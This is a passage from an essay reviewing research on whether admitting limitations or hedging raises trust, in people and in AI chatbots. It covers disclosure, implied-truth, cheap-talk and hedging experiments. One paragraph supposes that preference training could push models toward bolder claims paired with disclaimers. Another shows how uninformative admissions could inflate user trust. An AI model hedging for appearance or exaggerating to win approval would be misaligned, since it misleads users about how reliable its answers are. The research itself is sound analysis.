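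Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, argued that people are more attentive when a source's confidence doesn't match its expertise, so an expert can persuade better by sounding unsure and a non-expert by sounding certain. Three experiments supported this claim. In one, people read a restaurant recommendation from an expert or a non-expert who sounded either certain or uncertain.

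The finding did not hold up when the experiment was repeated, which matters to anyone designing a chatbot that many people regard as an expert. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 1,018 people, under a plan the journal reviewed before they collected the data. Experts persuaded better when they sounded certain, the reverse of the original result. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52), which means that a random reader of the certain expert would be more persuaded than a random reader of the uncertain one about 58% of the time. For non-experts the difference was 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The reason the source gave for being certain or uncertain made no difference, though the researchers had expected it might.

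This is consistent with the advertising studies, because the admissions are about different things. The advertisements in the 1974 study disclaimed superiority in some respects, which made people more likely to believe their claims about others. A critic who says "I'm not sure this restaurant is good" is doubting their only claim, so there is no other claim for the admission to make more believable. Similarly, a chatbot that hedges its main conclusion will probably make that conclusion less persuasive, whereas an admission about a side issue may make it more persuasive.

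Some audiences may still reward moderate confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain, presumably because advisers then had no good reason to hedge. These people seem to judge whether an adviser's confidence suits the question. That is better than treating either confidence or doubt as a good sign, but it works only if they have some idea how hard the question is.

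### Concessions in live argument

Most of these experiments use short texts written by researchers, but Change My View, a Reddit forum, provides a record of real arguments. Users post an opinion and mark the comments that changed their mind, so researchers can compare successful comments with unsuccessful ones. In *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) identified argumentative concessions in both kinds of comment, partly by hand and partly with a classifier. They expected more concessions in the successful comments, based on theories of argument, but found them almost equally common in both.

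The null result agrees with the average effect of two-sided messages, but it is weak evidence that concessions do nothing. Commenters choose when to concede, and if they do so more often when their case is weak, a real benefit would be hard to see in the totals. The forum is also unusual, since people post there because they are willing to change their minds and may need little reassurance that a commenter is fair-minded. Finally, a count of concessions treats minor and serious ones alike, such as granting that a tax would raise prices slightly and granting that it would defeat its own purpose.

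### When a disclosure changes the advice

So far, the advice has been the same with and without the admission. In real life, an adviser who has to admit a weakness may also give different advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this for conflicts of interest, where an adviser earns more if the client makes a particular choice. Disclosing such a conflict is an admission of limitation because it gives the client a reason to trust the advice less.

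In the experiment Cain describes, 147 students acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and gave each estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in half of these cases a note in large, bold type under the suggestion disclosed this.

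| How the adviser earned more | Average suggestion | Suggestion compared with the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which self-interested advisers exaggerated the value of the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect a warned client to apply, and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in later experiments (*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, 2011).

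Disclosure might still have protected the estimators if they had discounted the advice enough, but people generally discounted biased advice too little. Another experiment in Cain's dissertation suggests why. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or only that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. Students who saw high suggestions answered about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who saw low ones, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. The study had only about 14 students for each combination of suggestion and warning, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But it provides no evidence that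 a vague warning, the kind most like "AI can make mistakes", protects people from a wrong number they have just read.

Other researchers have found that disclosure can improve advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews this dispute. Koch and Schmidt found less biased advice when clients received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could penalise bad advice, and Sah when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker argue that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In several of them, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so advice outside that range could not be an honest mistake. Real doctors are more often biased without realising it, and their patients can rarely tell.

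Cain helped run the original experiments and is not neutral. But the two sides' results are compatible, because disclosure seems to work better when clients can later find out that the advice was bad.

Disclosure can reduce trust without reducing reliance. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could refuse without the adviser knowing. People probably feel less of this pressure with a chatbot, because they can simply end the conversation.

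Exaggeration may carry over to AI models more easily, even though a model need not feel guilt or expect readers to discount its claims. If raters forgive bold claims followed by disclaimers, preference training could make claims bolder and disclaimers more common.

### The conditions that recur

Each condition below either appears in more than one line of research or explains why two lines of research have conflicting findings. The quality of the evidence for these conditions varies widely.

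| Condition | An admission is more likely to help when | It is less likely to help when | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to stay silent | The source seems to volunteer it | A rule requires it, or the audience sees it as a tactic | Moderate: advertising studies and one set of mock trials |
| Who reveals the flaw | The source mentions it before a critic does | A critic mentions it first | Moderate: mock trials, with some inconsistent results |
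| What the flaw concerns | It is minor and separate from the main claim | It casts doubt on the main claim | Good for doubt about the main claim, from Løhre and colleagues; weaker for minor flaws |
| Order and attention | It follows good points and the reader is distracted | It comes first, or the reader is attentive | Weak to moderate: small groups in Ein-Gar and colleagues |
| Established expertise | The source's competence is not in question | The audience doubts the source's competence | Weak: the main finding on experts failed to replicate |
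| The alternative | The source would otherwise deny having any flaw | The source would otherwise say nothing | Moderate: two experiments by Altenmüller and colleagues |

A speaker can follow both pieces of advice on order by mentioning a flaw after their own good points (the blemishing effect) but before an opponent raises it (stealing thunder).

Little of the evidence here supports the old idea that admitting a weakness raises trust only when the speaker has established expertise. Social psychologists have described a pratfall effect, in which highly competent people gain influence after a clumsy accident such as spilling coffee. Ein-Gar and colleagues attribute this to the accident making them seem more human. But spilling coffee has no bearing on whether a person's advice is right. It is the clearest case of a flaw separate from the main claim, and that separation may matter more than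 the person's expertise.

How an admission is delivered may also affect trust. Herbst, Finkel and colleagues (2012) suggested that a disclaimer read very fast at the end of an advertisement can make the advertiser seem to have something to hide. A chatbot's disclaimer in small grey type might have the same effect, although people may have stopped noticing it.

By these conditions, "I'm not a doctor and could be wrong" is a poor way to win trust, because it can look obligatory and casts doubt on the whole answer. "These figures are from adults and I haven't covered children, but the recommended dose is clear" should do better with an adult who asked about their own dose. It seems voluntary, concerns something this user doesn't need, and follows the useful part of the answer. It is also good advice if the dose is right, but if the dose is wrong, it leads the user to doubt the coverage of children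 instead of the dose. An audit that counted only standard disclaimers would miss it.

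## How can an admission that carries no information raise trust?

A user who knew that a model's admissions were unrelated to its errors would ignore the admissions. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and adds "I could be wrong" to a fifth of its answers at random. Its answers are right 70% of the time with or without the phrase, so a well-informed user has no reason to treat them differently. Such an admission can raise trust only if the user holds a false belief about either which answers a model hedges or which models admit limits, and both mistakes are easy to make.

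### The answers left without a hedge

Imagine a user who knows that this model is right 70% of the time overall, perhaps from a published test, but who assumes that its hedged answers are right only 40% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the user expects 70 to be right. They expect 8 of those to be among the 20 hedged answers, which leaves 62 among the other 80:

(0.70 − 0.2 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 77.5%

The unhedged answers are in fact right only 70% of the time, so the user overestimates them by 7.5 percentage points.

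The same user underestimates the hedged answers by 30 points. Over 100 answers the two mistakes cancel out, so average trust does not rise, but the random hedges can still change what the user does. Someone who acts only on answers they think are at least 75% likely to be right would act on none of this model's answers if it never hedged. With the random hedges, they act on all 80 unhedged answers, about 24 of which are wrong.

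The user overestimates the accuracy of unhedged answers by h(p − q)/(1 − h), where p is the model's overall accuracy, h is the share of answers it hedges, and q is the accuracy the user assumes for hedged answers. If p − q is 30 points, the overestimate is 1.6 points when the model hedges 5% of its answers and 20 points when it hedges 40%. A disclaimer on every answer can't mislead users this way, because there are no unhedged answers for them to overestimate.

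The user's assumption is understandable. It amounts to believing that the model hedges 40% of its wrong answers and about 11% of its right ones. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so someone used to them could easily expect a new model's hedges to carry information too.

The calculation requires the user to have a fixed idea of the model's overall accuracy. Without one, they might trust the hedged answers less and leave their opinion of the others unchanged.

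### What warning labels do to unlabelled headlines

The best evidence that people infer something from a missing warning comes from research on false news. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began to mark some false stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers can't examine every story, so a story without the tag may be one that they found to be true or one that they never checked. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that a rational reader should believe a headline less when it has a tag and more when it doesn't. For example, if a reader thinks that a headline is 50% likely to be true, and that fact-checkers tag 40% of false headlines and no true ones, the lack of a tag should raise the reader's estimate to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%.

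In the first experiment, 5,271 people recruited online judged 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no tags, while others saw a "disputed" tag on six of the twelve false headlines. The tag lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The untagged headlines, whether true or false, were rated 0.011 higher than the same headlines in the group that saw no tags.

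In the second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each story. The warning was more obvious this time, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. The table shows how often people said they would consider sharing.

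| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines carried stamps, the false headlines left unstamped gained about six points, even though the instructions explained that an unstamped headline might not have been checked. Afterwards, 38.3% of this group said they thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps cut that figure to 16.0% and removed the effect, because a missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the story.

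Stamping some false headlines made people less willing to share those, but more willing to share unstamped false ones, by nearly half as much. At that rate, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would make people more willing, overall, to share false news. Pennycook and colleagues add that the effect may be weaker if readers believe that most stories go unchecked.

These readers were largely right to trust the unstamped headlines more. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 80% of the unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. Accurate warnings had the side effect of making readers more likely to believe the false headlines that had no stamp. If hedges are placed at random, however, a missing hedge gives readers no reason to trust a claim more. So the experiment shows that people draw conclusions from missing warnings, but not that they do so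 when the warnings are meaningless.

Labels on AI-generated images come closer to that case, because they disclose how a picture was made but not whether the claim beside it is true. In the user study *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), these labels made people more likely to believe misinformation illustrated with ordinary, unlabelled images and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated ones. One possible reason, according to the study, is that people misread the label as a warning about truth. But the study notes that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover from AI labels on headlines, so the effect may not be reliable. Only experiments with AI systems can show whether a model's hedging on some claims makes people accept more of the errors it doesn't flag.

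### What an admission suggests about the model

The other false belief is that the model is careful in general. A user may infer this from an admission, just as a car buyer may trust a dealer who mentions a slow heater.

Suppose a user thinks a new model is equally likely to be careful, with 85% of its answers right, or careless, with 55% right. The user therefore expects 70% of its answers to be right. They also believe that 60% of careful models admit their limits, compared with 30% of careless ones. The model then says that it can make mistakes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is careful becomes

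(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 2/3

and its expected accuracy becomes

2/3 × 85% + 1/3 × 55% = 75%

If the model makes no admission, the accuracy the user expects from it falls to about 66%. A developer could therefore raise this user's trust by nine points by training the model to admit its limits, even if its answers stayed the same.

If training makes every model admit limits equally often, the two rates in the formula are equal and cancel out. The correct figure is again 70%, but a user who still relies on the old rates will get 75%. Those rates may once have been right for human advisers or earlier models, and the user cannot tell from the conversation that they have changed. The error grows if the user treats admissions in three separate conversations as three independent pieces of evidence, and so expects the model to be right about 82% of the time.

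This kind of mistake raises trust in all of the model's answers, including the one that contains the admission, so it could make even a universal disclaimer persuasive. The effect depends entirely on what the user believes about models. If they expect 40% of careful models to admit limits, instead of 60%, expected accuracy rises only to about 72%. If they assume that lawyers wrote the disclaimer for every model, expected accuracy doesn't rise at all. If they think careless models are twice as likely as careful ones to admit limits, it falls to 65%.

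### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. A two-year warranty is not cheap talk, because the seller has to pay for repairs if the machine breaks down. A model gives up nothing by saying "I could be wrong," so the statement is cheap talk when it concerns a question the user can't check.

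Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when two friends arrange where to meet. But an adviser may want to look knowledgeable while the client wants the truth. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, found that experts who want a reputation for having accurate information typically don't want to report truthfully what they have observed, even when the listener later judges them against the facts. In equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates how the other behaves, these experts can credibly communicate only part of what they know.

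In equilibrium, listeners also know how much to discount what they hear. Real listeners have to learn this, and experiments on confidence show how they respond when they can check an adviser and when they can't.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, reports the first of these experiments. It found that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. According to *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which a witness was either certain or unsure and either did or didn't get a time wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. The groups were small, but a second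 experiment with 103 people had a similar result. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later argued that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they see evidence of how well the two match.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied whether people could get that evidence. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received advice from a fictional adviser, and could then revise their guesses. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. In the second study, 377 people received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, could buy it, or received none. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

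Without feedback, people moved 0.93 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.60 of the way towards unconfident ones, regardless of whether the advice was right. With free feedback, they followed accurate advisers more, and confidence no longer had a significant effect. So when people couldn't check a hedge about the main claim, it made the advice less persuasive, in line with the restaurant experiment by Løhre and colleagues.

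Once people discovered errors, they found unconfident advisers more credible than confident ones. In the first study, where everyone received feedback, people rated the credibility of advisers who were always wrong at 2.84 out of 5 if they had been unconfident and 2.23 if they had been confident. Advisers who were always right scored 3.67 if unconfident and 4.00 if confident. In the free-feedback part of the second study, the penalty for being right but unconfident was not statistically significant. An adviser who hedges everything can thus protect its reputation against errors while losing little credibility when it is right. In both studies, however, confidence made no significant difference to how far people with free feedback followed the advice.

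Misplaced confidence is also safer for the person who shows it when it isn't tied to a particular claim. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) showed people videos of two men answering questions on a tablet, one briskly and the other hesitantly. Participants picked one as a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces. Some believed the men in the videos were practising this task, while others believed they were rating products. Everyone then learned that both men had scored below average in the practice. Among people who thought they had watched the practice, the share choosing the confident man fell from 83% to 47%. Among the others, it fell only from 77% to 63%.

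A general disclaimer such as "I can make mistakes" is also not tied to any claim, so a right answer doesn't refute it and a wrong answer seems to confirm it. By analogy with this experiment, which tested displays of confidence and not admissions, the trust gained from a disclaimer may last even after users find particular errors.

### Would feedback teach users to discount empty admissions?

Feedback would correct the belief about the source fairly quickly. In the earlier example, one admission made the odds two to one that the model was careful. If the user then checked ten answers and found only five right, the odds would become about 14 to one that it was careless. The user doesn't need to understand why the admission was misleading, because the model's record outweighs it.

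Users take much longer to discover that hedges are random. To tell reliably whether hedged answers are right 40% or 70% of the time, a user would need to check about 20 of them. If the model hedges one answer in five, the user would need about 100 answers to get that many, and would have to keep a separate count for the hedged ones. A user can't learn much from one error, because even a model whose hedges track its errors well will sometimes be wrong when it doesn't hedge and right when it does.

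People also don't check very often. Sah and colleagues let participants earn up to two lottery tickets per photograph and offered them feedback for one ticket. Participants bought feedback about 22% of the time overall, about 32% when the adviser was unconfident and 13% when the adviser was confident. Even at the higher rate, a chatbot user would need more than 300 answers to check 20 hedged ones. Users would least often check the unhedged answers, which random hedges make people trust too much.

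There seem to be no good figures on how often chatbot users find out whether an answer was right. The rate must vary greatly with the question. A programmer learns within seconds that code won't run, though a subtle bug may stay hidden for months. Someone who follows bad advice about a cold will probably recover anyway and may credit the advice. Checking a medical answer properly usually takes more effort than buying feedback did in the experiment, but the stakes are higher than those of a lottery ticket. The 22% could therefore be too high or too low for real use.

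Even people who have evidence of a speaker's accuracy need to pay attention to use it. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with one witness who was always confident, even when wrong, and another who was confident only when right. Adults later believed the second witness more. But five- and six-year-olds relied on the first, and so did adults who were doing another task at the same time.

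Users can sometimes judge an admission before they know whether the answer was right. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, found that people forgave a confident speaker who was wrong but had strong evidence, and trusted a confident speaker less if the speaker was right but had weak evidence. A user could similarly check whether a hedge comes with a reason, such as a lack of trials in pregnant women. This works only if the reason is genuine and the user can assess it.

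A developer or an outside tester could count how often a model's hedged and unhedged answers are right far more easily than individual users could. If users knew that both kinds were right 70% of the time, they would have no reason to overrate the unhedged ones.

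## What do admissions by AI systems do to users' trust?

In most experiments, when an AI system expresses doubt about an answer, people trust and follow that answer less. General disclaimers barely change how much people say they trust the system. A few studies have found more trust in systems that express moderate doubt or leave doubtful details vague, but in the best-documented case the answers had also become more accurate.

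### Random hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested what happens when a system's hedges are unrelated to its errors. In 2023 they gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Three groups also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, four right and four wrong, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot.

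One of these groups saw no hedges. In the second, a random half of the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A fourth group worked without the AI. All participants could search the internet.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
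|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on every measure in the table except the belief that the system was trustworthy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any measure.

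People who saw "I'm not sure" were less keen to use the system, but they didn't rate it significantly more or less trustworthy. The trustworthiness score averages questions about ability, benevolence and integrity, so a gain in perceived integrity could have cancelled out a loss in perceived ability. Similarly, the science blogger who admitted an error seemed to have more integrity but less expertise.

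Impersonal hedges reduced agreement with the hedged answers by more than the comparison between groups suggests. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant difference. Yet they wanted to use the system significantly more than people who saw first-person hedges did and, if anything, slightly more than people who saw no hedges.

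People's explanations for the hedges suggest a reason. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. "It's unclear" seems to warn people about the answer without making them think less of the system, so a company that wanted to keep its customers would have a reason to prefer it to "I'm not sure".

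More than half of the participants who saw hedges took them as signs that the system couldn't answer the question, although the researchers had placed the hedges at random. Only a few participants suspected a tactic. One wrote that the system hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". Others thought the hedges were meant to protect its credibility or avoid liability.

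### Why did random hedges help?

Hedges unrelated to the AI's errors still made people more accurate, mainly because people relied too much on an AI that was right only half the time. Those who worked without the AI did best.

In an exploratory analysis of the questions the AI got wrong, participants who saw no hedges answered 33% correctly, compared with about 48% for those who saw first-person hedges. On the questions the AI got right, the figures were about 89% and 90%. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one, whereas someone who doubts a chatbot's suggested drug dose still has to find the correct dose.

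The hedges also led some people to look for better information. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. A hedge that doesn't indicate whether an answer is wrong can still be useful if it prompts people to find out.

Whether it is useful on balance depends on how often the AI is right. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of right answers by about 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3.7 points when the AI was right. If p is the AI's accuracy, adding a hedge at random changes the share of right answers by

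8.4 × (1 − p) − 3.7 × p

This is positive only if the AI is right less than about 69% of the time. For the impersonal hedges, which raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right, the threshold is about 57%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a random first-person hedge would lower the user's accuracy by about 2.5 points. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, and the comparison of whole groups showed no loss on the questions that the AI got right. But they suggest that an empty hedge can help users of a less accurate model and hurt users of a more accurate one.

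Even an informative hedge helps little if the user can't do better than the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept recommendations with high confidence scores. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

### Hedges on the right answers and on the wrong ones

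The medical experiment tested only random hedges, so it couldn't show how much more an accurate hedge would help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared accurate and random hedges with 210 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants read recorded conversations in which a person told the AI model GPT-4.1 which pieces to place in a puzzle. The person could see the pattern they wanted to build but not the 24 pieces the AI had to choose from. An instruction such as "place the pink piece" might fit several pieces. Participants took the person's place and, for each move, rated how likely the AI was to have chosen the right piece. They then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen correctly in only about 36% of the moves.

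Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| The same, with a precise description of each chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Descriptions, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
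| Descriptions, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| The original messages, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

People who saw the original messages accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Describing the chosen piece helped them notice mistakes without making the AI sound less confident. Adding hedges to moves the researchers knew were wrong helped further, and people then judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. In this condition, acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 59% to 34%.

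A real system has no advance information about which of its moves are wrong, so for a more realistic version, the researchers had the model estimate how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They added a hedge whenever these probabilities were spread widely enough, and set the threshold so that the model would hedge about as often as it made mistakes.

This rule put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedges were on errors. Hedges placed at random would have done almost as well, because the AI was wrong in about 64% of all the moves in the study. On the hedged moves, the model's uncertainty was no higher for wrong moves than for right ones (AUROC 0.5). This version therefore comes close to testing admissions that carry no information.

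| Type of move | Accepted with the description only | Accepted when the AI's own uncertainty placed the hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

The hedges seem to have put people off right moves more than wrong ones. This may be because people could already tell from the descriptions that some of the wrong moves were wrong, so the hedges had less room to change their minds.

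However, none of the differences between hedges based on the AI's uncertainty and descriptions alone was statistically significant. The p-value was 0.22 for the wrong moves with a hedge and 0.09 for all the right moves together, where acceptance fell from 78.6% to 60.1%. The fall from 87% to 49% is based on 13 moves, and the researchers treated it as purely descriptive.

The evidence that targeting matters is stronger. When the AI hedged only on its errors, people accepted right moves 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it hedged based on its own uncertainty, the gap was significantly smaller, at 10 points. The AI sounded about equally unsure in both versions, so people noticed the doubt in each. It's therefore fairly clear that well-targeted hedges are better than badly targeted ones, but it isn't clear that badly targeted hedges are worse than none.

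The AI's low accuracy also makes any change that makes people more suspicious look more helpful than it would with a more accurate AI. Suppose the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong moves at the rates in the first table. With descriptions alone, about 75% of their decisions would have been correct, compared with about 59% with the hedges based on the AI's uncertainty. People would probably adjust to a better AI, so the real gap might be smaller.

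### Do people trust the unhedged answers more?

A user who expects a model to hedge its mistakes might put too much trust in the answers it doesn't hedge, just as readers were more likely to believe false headlines that carried no warning. The two experiments above provide a rough check of this, although neither was designed for it.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the wrong answers. When only some answers were hedged, people who saw impersonal hedges accepted 67% of the unhedged wrong answers, and people who saw first-person hedges accepted 56%. So there is no sign that random hedges made people more likely to accept unhedged errors, and the first-person hedges may have made people more careful with every answer.

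In the puzzle study, acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62% when the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges, but the rise was not significant. When the researchers hedged only errors, acceptance of the errors they left unhedged fell from 51% to 37%.

Participants in both studies spent less than half an hour on the task and had no outside information about how often the AI was right. Someone who has used a chatbot for months may have a much firmer idea of its accuracy, and people need such an idea to make the mistake. At least one participant in the medical study already reasoned this way, writing, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

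### Wording that changes scrutiny but not trust

Hedged wording can also affect what people notice without measurably changing how much they say they trust the system. *Critical or Compliant?* cites earlier research as showing that a hedged tone lowers trust, but its own experiment didn't find this.

In that experiment, 800 people each saw one picture with a description of a moral situation, along with an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Separately, they changed the tone by swapping in hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", or confident ones such as "definitely" and "it is evident that".

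| Tone | Said the reasoning contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone made people significantly less likely to report an error than a neutral tone did. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, though a small effect on trust may have gone undetected. When the reasoning was flawed, people who noticed the problem gave the system an average trust score of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for people who missed it. If tone affected trust only by changing how many people noticed errors, a ten-percentage-point difference in detection would change average trust by about 0.1 points. The observed difference between the hedged and confident versions was 0.14 points, which the study was too small to distinguish from zero.

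The subject may also have mattered. People have their own opinions about moral questions, so they can agree with a verdict without relying on the AI's reasoning, but they usually have no opinion about a rare disease.

Wording has a clearer effect on confidence when the question is factual. UC Irvine (2025) reports on experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which people's confidence in an answer rose with the confidence expressed in its explanation, from low to medium to high. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. An admission that takes several sentences might therefore raise confidence through its length while lowering it through its content, though these experiments didn't test that.

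### The same hedge in another language

The effect of a hedge also depends on what people are used to hearing. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each of those three languages. Participants saw difficult geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language.

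In French and German, people relied on hedged replies about as much as in English. In Japanese, the same people relied more on replies that expressed any degree of confidence or doubt, including hedged ones. When the researchers told GPT-4o to include such an expression in every answer, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak, while 96% of its English ones were moderate or strong. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a Japanese listener has less reason to read a hedge as real doubt.

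So making a model hedge more often doesn't necessarily reduce reliance on it. If hedging became as routine for chatbots in English, English speakers might learn to ignore it too. They would no longer be misled by empty hedges, but they would also miss the useful ones. The experiment compared languages, not users before and after such a change, so it is only indirect evidence that this would happen.

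Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on answers that express certainty. Adding "I'm certain" to an answer may remind people that the AI could have been uncertain.

### General disclaimers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) observe in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that the major chatbots all warn users about mistakes, but that users still often accept wrong answers without checking them. Experiments suggest some reasons for this.

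Metzger and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, tested a disclaimer and an authoritative style separately in an online study with 594 people. Warning people in advance that a chatbot might give wrong information didn't affect their trust in it, but an authoritative style increased their trust. People who trusted the chatbot more also had more favourable attitudes towards the topic afterwards. A chatbot that opens with a warning and then answers with complete confidence may therefore be as persuasive as one that gives no warning.

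Disclaimers may still affect what people do. Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested them on 199 students in a Canadian university database course in spring 2024. The students completed an assignment for bonus marks with access to a tutor based on GPT-4. For about half, every reply from the tutor ended with a reminder of its limits, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

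Students first answered a question on their own and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor did poorly on this question. On average, students' scores fell by 0.10 out of 1 after they used the tutor, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). They also wrote significantly longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22. The disclaimer made no significant difference to their trust in the tutor, how helpful they found it, or whether they intended to use it again.

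Bo and colleagues' result is too uncertain to support their conclusion that disclaimers improved students' performance, or their recommendation of disclaimers as an easy way to reduce overreliance. An effect of the size they observed, about 0.27 standard deviations, would take around 425 students to detect reliably. The test also involved one question on which the tutor gave poor advice, so it couldn't show whether the disclaimer would have made students reject good advice as well. Bo and colleagues also warn that the effect may wear off.

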